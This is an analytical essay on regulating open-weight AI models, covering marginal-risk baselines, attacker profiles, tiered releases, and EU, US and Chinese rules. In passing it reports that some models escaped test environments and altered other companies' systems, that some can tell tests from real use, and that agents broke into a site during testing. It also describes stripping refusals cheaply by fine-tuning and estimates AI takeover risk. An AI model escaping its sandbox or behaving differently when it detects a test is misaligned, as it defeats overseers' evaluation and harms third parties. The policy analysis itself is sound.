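Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would also be unfair, because it would hold the newest developer responsible for everything others had released before. The measurement would have to account for better defences too. If each release raises the risk by 5% and improved defences then cut it by 5%, every round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 2% lower than at the start. A regulator would therefore need to know both how much risk a release adds and how the total risk is changing.

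Real measurements are far too rough to detect small increases. The laboratory trial with beginners could not have detected an increase of 5%, so a series of small additions could go on for years before any test picked them up.

### Compared with what?

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, mentions closed models and existing technologies as possible baselines for marginal risk. A regulator could also use the best open model already available. The choice of baseline can change the result. In the invented example below, six of every 100 attempts at some attack succeed with the help of a new open model.

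| What attackers would use otherwise | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 2 | 4 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 4 | 2 |
| The best open model already available | 5 | 1 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the new model triples the danger or that it increases the danger by a fifth, depending on what it compares the model with. Comparing it with the best existing open model gives the smallest increase, but hides accumulated risk.

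Developers often argue that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model anyway. If they are right, then

harm prevented by stopping one release = added harm per month × months until an equal open model appears

An open model that would cause 12 extra break-ins a year would cause four in four months. If an equally capable open model will be released four months later anyway, blocking the first release prevents only those four.

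But every developer can make this argument. If five of them would each publish such a model four months apart, each can say that holding back would prevent only four months of harm, although a rule that stopped all five would prevent 20. The right baseline therefore depends on how many developers the rule covers. A company deciding alone should count four months. A regulator with power over every developer should count much more, and a national regulator should count something in between, because it can't stop foreign laboratories.

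A four-month delay can also prevent more harm than the formula suggests. If software makers use the time to repair a third of the flaws a model could exploit, its release will do less harm. The claim that an equally capable model is on its way is a forecast by a company that wants to publish, so a regulator could reasonably ask which model the company means and when it is due.

### What to count on each side

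Comparing an open model with a closed one is misleading if the regulator assumes that the closed one is safe. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this and want analysts to check how well a closed model's defences work. A simple sum shows why. If t is the chance that the closed model's weights leak to everyone, and b is the share of attackers who get past its safeguards, then

share of attackers whom the closed model helps = t + (1 − t) × b

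If t is 2% and b is 10%, the closed model helps about 12% of attackers, and an open release that helped all of them would add the other 88%. If half the attackers could get past the safeguards, the closed model would already help 51%, and the open release would add only 49%. These numbers are made up, and developers rarely publish the ones a regulator would need. The estimate for the open release is also too high, because some attackers couldn't run a large model even if it were free.

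Not every theft of a closed model's weights would make them public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes RAND's scale of five kinds of thief, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions on a top-priority mission. The second kind is a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be able to steal one. That is reassuring if the thief keeps the weights, but a thief who posts them online gives everyone a model that nobody has tested as an open release.

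Users can get past a closed model's safeguards with published jailbreaks. Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the company's servers.

Other failures are hard for outsiders to see. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can more easily go unnoticed before release. This affects open models too, but anyone can retest a published model, whereas a closed developer decides who may examine its model. Outsiders also can't check whether a company follows its own safety policy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so a comparison limited to public use of closed models would miss that attack.

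For an open release, the regulator has to assess the most dangerous copy that others could make, rather than the file the developer publishes. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model, so even an ordinary user can download a copy without them. Copies can also become less safe by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals.

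Nobody can monitor every copy of an openly released model. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as how people abuse similar closed models, and watching the modified versions that appear on public sites. This would miss a private copy on a criminal's machine.

Mistakes are more harmful with an open model because it can't be recalled. Suppose that tests wrongly clear a model, and the danger is discovered a month later. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after one month of harm. Copies of an open model might stay useful to attackers for two years, so the same mistake could do 24 times as much damage. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit for open models, as Tse and colleagues recommend, even when the open and closed versions are equally capable.

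### Tiers of release

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Before release, a developer would test the model against specific threats, using the best standards available at the time. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials the developer had checked could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank are the precedent, since they give approved scientists access to sensitive records under security rules.

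Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can't get the weights. If no form of release were safe enough, the developer would withhold the model.

Checking credentials protects the weights only if every approved researcher keeps them secret, and users of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked its weights. The sandbox is safer because it doesn't rely on researchers' secrecy, but it can't support all the research that needs a local copy.

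The burden of proof is a more basic difficulty. The think tank wants developers to demonstrate safety, but Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Anthropic similarly acknowledged that month, in discussing Claude Opus 4.6, that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out the next level of danger. No strong model could pass if a regulator took "demonstrated safety" literally, but developers who only had to show that their tests had found nothing alarming would benefit from using weak tests. The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, so it doesn't settle how much evidence would be enough.

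### New tests and three zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is more detailed. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese company that is a leading publisher of open weights. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, so the company helped write rules for releases like its own.

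Before training, a developer would filter dangerous material out of the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this difference grows with model size. Before release, the developer would attack its own model, using hostile fine-tuning and other methods, and compare the result with existing tools and closed models. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights.

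Old test results would not cover a changed model. The developer would have to repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to

- the training data
- the training that follows the main run
- the model's design
- its ability to use tools or act by itself
- the way the developer releases it

The last trigger matters most for open weights because a company that had tested a model for use through its own app could not rely on those results when it decided to publish the weights.

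The developer would then put the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protection | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or offers the model online while it assesses the weights |
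| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber danger | Suspends the release |

Z.AI says that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, that other users then got access online, and that it published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Staging a release gives testers time, but it doesn't make the published weights harder to alter, and the House committees' report suggests that the company's safeguards take few resources to remove.

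Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them needs the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests and industry self-regulation. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it brings back the problem of a moving baseline. Open models nearly always trail closed ones, so a model that is well below the frontier in 2028 could still be more dangerous than anything available today. The red lines are supposed to catch such a model, but simplified tests might not show that it had crossed one.

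### Who is the attacker?

Regulators can't compare two laboratories' tests for the same danger if one laboratory assumed an amateur attacker and the other a skilled team. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe the attackers they feared in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Magic, a small AI company, was unusually precise and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Major publishers of open weights such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions.

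Zhang wants developers to profile an imagined attacker before they test, rating the attacker's skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. An independent body would check that the tests match the profile and record both in a public register, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. A developer then couldn't switch to a weaker attacker after seeing what a stronger one had achieved.

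One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. This attacker already knows the science, so a test should measure help with planning and use trained biologists as stand-ins. The other example is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million and at most a week, much like the group that threatened the hospital. They know little about their target, so a test should measure how quickly they could learn about it from a model.

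The profile also determines how many tries a test should allow. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes five tries has about a 10% chance of at least one success. With 100 tries, the chance is 87%.

The attacker profiles still need careful definitions. Zhang describes the graduate as someone who knows little beyond consumer AI apps, but gives this attacker a rating meant for people who run their own models. The difference matters a lot for an open release, because someone who can run models needs only the download, while someone who can use only an app needs another person to modify and host the model.

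Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A regulator also can't tell from a profile how many people fit it, and a danger from ten people worldwide calls for a different rule than a danger from ten thousand.

### A price in lives

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the drawbacks of keeping the model closed. They also left out the possibility that AI escapes human control. A 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, tries to weigh all of these. It appeared after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

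The author estimates that open models at that level would kill about 100,000 people a year. This is an average over all possible outcomes, and it comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author puts the increase in that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33% or deadlier pandemics. The author expects some attacks to inspire others, which could make up the difference, but calls the estimate very uncertain.

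To compare these deaths with economic benefits, the author values a life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider damage of a pandemic. This puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset it, open weights would have to raise economic output about 0.1% to 1% above what it would be if the same models were available only in closed form. The author doubts that they would, and concludes that on these grounds alone, publishing such models would do more harm than good.

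The author then adds the danger of AI takeover and reaches the opposite conclusion. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies fine-tune models and study their internals, and also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks there is roughly a 30% chance of a takeover and that AI may kill about 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes, which is 1.6 billion of eight billion people. Reducing that number even slightly would outweigh 100,000 deaths, as the table shows.

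| Expected deaths from advanced AI | Reduction that would offset 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1.6 billion (the author's view) | 1 part in 16,000 |
| 160 million | 1 part in 1,600 |
| 16 million | 1 part in 160 |
| 1.6 million | 1 part in 16 |

The conclusion therefore depends far more on the author's fear of a takeover than on the estimate for pandemics. It also assumes that open weights make a takeover less likely, which nobody has measured. The author concedes that open weights could make a takeover more likely by helping more people build powerful AI. An increase of one part in 16,000 in that likelihood would double the expected death toll instead of offsetting it.

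It is also disputed how much credit an open release should get for helping outside safety research. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. The author replied that some used models with 70 billion parameters, but accepted that there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. If small models provide most of the benefit, developers could publish those and hold back the most capable ones.

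The figure of 100,000 deaths is also relative to a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards, so it is too high for a decision about a single release. If an equally capable open model would appear four months later, stopping one release would save about 33,000 lives, and fewer if attackers could get much of the same help from closed models. Better defences would lower the number further. The author guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that strict screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of it at this level of ability.

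The author doesn't campaign for publishing such models, and advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against it. But the author expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for openness would also weaken if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, because those researchers would then need published weights less.

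## Where have governments drawn the line between open and closed releases?

As of autumn 2026, the European Union, the United States and China all let companies publish the weights of powerful models. The EU excuses all but the most powerful open models from some paperwork. American export rules have restricted closed weights but not published ones, while the safety laws of California and New York treat both alike. Several of these rules identify dangerous models by their training compute, and some of the best open-weight models fall below the thresholds.

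### What the EU excuses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, on the European market. It applies to foreign developers too. Article 53 requires the developer to

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information about the model to firms that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
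- publish a summary of the training data

In the EU, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other firms, as long as it publishes the weights and explains the model's design and use. Foreign developers of these models also don't need a representative in the EU. Developers must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. This makes sense because, although anyone can study the published weights, they don't show what the developer trained the model on.

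The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as open source only if its licence lets people use, change and share it without paying. A ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users disqualifies it. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it would probably fail, as would the new Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement.

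The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the EU. The developer of such a model, open or closed, has to test it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks found. The developer also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights, but according to its preamble, developers should notify the Commission early partly because complying may be harder after an open release.

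The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adapts the duty to prevent theft to open models. Developers that sign the code have to secure a model's weights only until they publish them. They don't have to secure the weights at all if a more capable model is already available for download. This second exemption applies a simple version of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is less capable than one anyone can download for free.

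### How the compute test works

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results, its size and how many people use it.

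One can estimate the compute with a slightly more careful version of the rule of thumb used earlier:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

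A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about an eighth of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those. In a "mixture of experts" model, the parameters are divided into groups, and a small part of the model selects a few groups for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token.

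| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Kimi K2 if it used all its parameters | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

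Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2 on about 52 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, used more training compute, but Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still well below the threshold.

Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, which came out 18 months earlier and used more than six times as much training compute. A regulator who went by compute alone would therefore rank the two in the wrong order, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ by 2026 to catch equally capable models.

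A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and can't lower it by deliberately making the model do badly on tests. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe. The Commission could use its power to designate smaller models to cover dangerous ones below the threshold, provided it notices them before their weights are public.

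### When does someone who modifies a model become responsible?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

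The rule protects small users of open models. A university that fine-tunes a model on legal documents will use far less than a third of the compute used to train the model originally, so it doesn't take on the duties of a company like Meta.

But removing a model's refusals is also very cheap. The House committees put the cost for one of Zhipu's models at about $4,400. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $4,400 buys 1,760 hours, or roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone modifying Kimi K2.5 could use over 700 times as much compute without becoming its provider.

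The original developer of a model with systemic risk has to consider before release that someone might remove its refusals, because the developer's risk assessment covers foreseeable misuse. For a model like Kimi K2.5, which the EU doesn't presume to pose systemic risk, these provisions don't require either the developer or the person who removes the refusals to test the modified model. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 that existing rules were not equipped for the risks of open weights, and this gap supports that warning. Other laws still apply to someone who uses the modified model to commit a crime.

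### America's decision to monitor

NTIA's July 2024 report to President Biden is the closest the US government has come to a considered public position on open weights. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed indicators of danger, and act if the evidence justified it. Possible actions included restricting access to the weights and investing in defences.

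This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when models had much weaker cyber skills. NTIA left for later the hard part, which was deciding how much evidence would be enough. Monitoring also works less well for open models than for closed ones, because evidence gathered after a release can change only how governments treat the next model. To get evidence in time to act on it, a government has to test models before their weights are public.

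In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, but his administration also came to favour open weights. CAISI now does some of NTIA's monitoring, testing Chinese open models and publishing the results.

### An export rule that exempted published weights

In its last days, the Biden administration restricted exports of closed model weights but not open ones. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could send such weights to most places without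 a licence. Outside the allied countries, the department would normally refuse a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad in data centres built around American chips. Among these, a controlled model remained controlled after it was fine-tuned or compressed. Cloud companies were told to ask foreign customers who trained such models whether they planned to export them.

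Published weights were exempt because American export rules don't cover published software and technology. National Law Review notes that the exemption also covered models derived from open weights, except for some that a developer had trained much further. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one customer in India, but not to publish the weights for anyone there to download.

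Exempting published models from the licence requirement makes more sense if the aim is to stop rival governments from getting models that American companies are trying to keep secret. It seems unreasonable if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. No company would publish its most valuable model just to avoid a licence application, so the exemption was not much of a loophole in practice.

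The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. But according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the announcement consisted of a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. The text, including the controls on weights, stayed in the federal regulations, and officials could have revived it without notice. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress.

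The formal rescission came in mid-November 2026, as part of a new rule on renting advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule was expected to take effect when the government published it on 19 November.

The Commerce Department used its export powers against closed models. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unpublished letter to the company. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners. According to National Law Review, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. A similar letter to Moonshot could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

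### The testing framework of August 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary tests of the most advanced models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that companies could give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order states that the programme is not a licensing system. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to write classified benchmarks to identify models with advanced hacking capabilities. David Sacks said officials had agreed to cover only models with clearly greater cyber ability than earlier ones, such as Mythos, rather than every new version.

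The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Reports of that meeting agree that open-weight models would be exempt but describe the exemption differently. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who said it covered open-source and open-weight models in general. A Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, says officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing.

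The two accounts may well describe the same exemption, since most of the leading open models are Chinese and the American companies at the meeting had most reason to care about the Chinese ones. But the difference matters to Meta and Reflection AI, which would have to decide whether to offer the government their open models. Only the framework's text could show which account is right, and the White House hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Straits Times had reported in August that the text might stay private.

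Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It is harder to justify hiding the list of covered models. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the government exempted open models because it thought them less dangerous, because it couldn't test Chinese ones without their developers' cooperation, or because of industry lobbying.

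### Would testing open models be pointless?

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exemption makes no sense. He opposes banning models just for being open, but thinks a company should have to make its model acceptably safe whether or not it later publishes the weights.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because the testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, the government would ask to test the next closed version but not the open one, though both could misbehave in the same way. He adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but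 didn't break into anyone else's systems.

The usual reply is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so criminals would not be using the version that passed the test. MacCarthy quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, although MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked.

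MacCarthy responds that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest argument, because a company can watch how customers fine-tune its model and stop them, and distillation produces a separate model that is usually less capable than the original.

Testing an open model is pointless if the test only checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, because users can remove the refusals. A tester can instead remove them first and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model can't do much harm, the developer can publish the weights with some confidence, and if it can, the developer finds out while it can still keep them private. Removable safeguards are therefore a reason to test open models more thoroughly. Ordinary users also benefit from tests of whether a model does harmful things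 on its own, such as breaking into someone else's computer, because most of them run the model as published.

Dealing with models that fail a test is harder. MacCarthy accepts that reviews need a ban on these models, which brings back the objection that only law-abiding users would obey it. He compares this objection to the one made against gun laws, but guns have to be manufactured and carried across borders, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, suggests that a ban on copying digital files is hard to enforce. His point about American hosts is stronger, because they would have to obey a ban.

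Testing could be useful even without a ban. The framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, enough time to warn software makers about some of the flaws the model can find. This warning is more valuable for an open model, because nobody can withdraw the model if attacks begin.

The voluntary programme gives Chinese laboratories little reason to take part. MacCarthy proposes making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, and using access to that market as leverage in talks with China. That could sway a developer that wants American customers for its paid services, but it would have less effect on one that only gives away its weights, since it earns nothing from American downloads. Moonshot let the American and British institutes test Kimi K3 shortly before it published the weights, so cooperation is possible without such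 a law.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes much lighter duties than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess each new model before release, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

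SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment covers open releases because it includes giving other people a model to modify or copy. But the law doesn't require a developer to shut down copies or take responsibility for everything strangers do with them. The requirement to explain how a company secures its weights applies only to unreleased weights. A company can publish the weights of a powerful model as long as it explains publicly how it assessed the danger and follows its own plan.

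The law also makes limited use of the idea of marginal risk. It doesn't count harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous release on the grounds that a rival's model is equally dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have blocked an open release only because people could remove the model's safeguards. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and brought the act close to the California law, though developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act makes no exception for open weights either.

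Neither law would have covered Kimi K2.5, because both use the same compute threshold as SB 1047. The laws mainly affect large American companies, including those that might one day publish a frontier model.

### What Congress might do

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would create similar duties nationwide. The bill's requirements would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says that companies training frontier models would have to publish information about those models and plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews.

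The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that gives a better idea of the numbers its sponsors had in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and required an outside audit every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defined a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

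These accounts of the bill describe limits based on a developer's size and a model's abilities, not on how the company releases the model. If the final text works that way, Meta would have to submit the same reports for an open model as for a closed one, and a small open-weight developer would have few duties. However, an auditor could verify how a company tested an open model but not how strangers used it later.

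In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, was revising the bill, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Under the first change, if a state later restricted open-weight releases, its stricter law could survive.

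The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, but Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Trahan may have a better chance of passing her version in 2027.

### One release under five rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to two real open-weight models, if they were released today, and to a hypothetical one from an American company with more than $500 million in revenue. The verdicts are inferences from the provisions described above.

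| Rule | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Imaginary American model (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if its licence doesn't qualify | Presumed to pose systemic risk, so tests, safeguards and incident reports too | The same as Llama |
| Export rule of January 2025, now rescinded | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
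| US testing framework of August 2026 | Reportedly exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Safety plan, assessment and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Much the same as in California |

Only the EU's rules distinguish between the two real models, and they place the heavier burden on the weaker one. None of the five would stop the imaginary company from publishing its weights after it had done the required work. The EU comes closest, because a developer that can't reduce a systemic risk enough may have to keep the model closed to comply.

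### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious of these is the computing power developers need for the next model.

The Commerce Department's November rule restricts remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*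 (2026) explains that foreign data centres that already have the chips need a licence too. They have 90 days to get one if they want to keep supplying significant computing power to such companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5:

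(5.8 × 10²⁴) / (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds

A Chinese laboratory that stayed below the threshold could therefore still train a strong open model, but slowly, and the model might be out of date when finished. The laboratory could also use chips inside China. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If Moonshot had sole use of them, they could do the same work in little more than a week.

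The rule may face trouble in court. WilmerHale notes that officials had earlier asked Congress for a law giving them power over remote access, which Congress hadn't passed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that the department now claims such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier statements.

Controls on chips slow the development of open and closed models alike, whether harmless or dangerous. Their advantage is that they take effect before there are any weights to copy.

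Governments could also apply controls to the companies that host models, since regulators can reach their offices and bank accounts. They could also limit foreign access to closed American models to keep foreign laboratories from distilling them. The June letters to Anthropic showed how much harm blunt limits of this kind can do.

### Does China limit open releases?

China regulates AI mainly as a service. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The rules don't cover an organisation that develops a model without offering such a service. A laboratory that only uploads weights for download therefore has far fewer duties than one that runs a chatbot, although most of the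 leading Chinese laboratories do both.

In July 2026, Chinese regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls on AI, according to reports discussed in Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The controls might restrict the transfer of model weights and training data abroad. At about the same time, President Xi Jinping repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

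These positions are hard to combine. A Chinese export ban on weights would face the same difficulty as the American ENFORCE Act, because a file that anyone in China can download will soon be available abroad. Officials could allow older or smaller models and hold back the strongest, or ask laboratories to wait before publishing. But any model that China wanted to keep from foreigners would have to stay closed to most Chinese users as well. Whatever the ministry was considering had not stopped Zhipu, one of the companies in the reported talks, from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by October.
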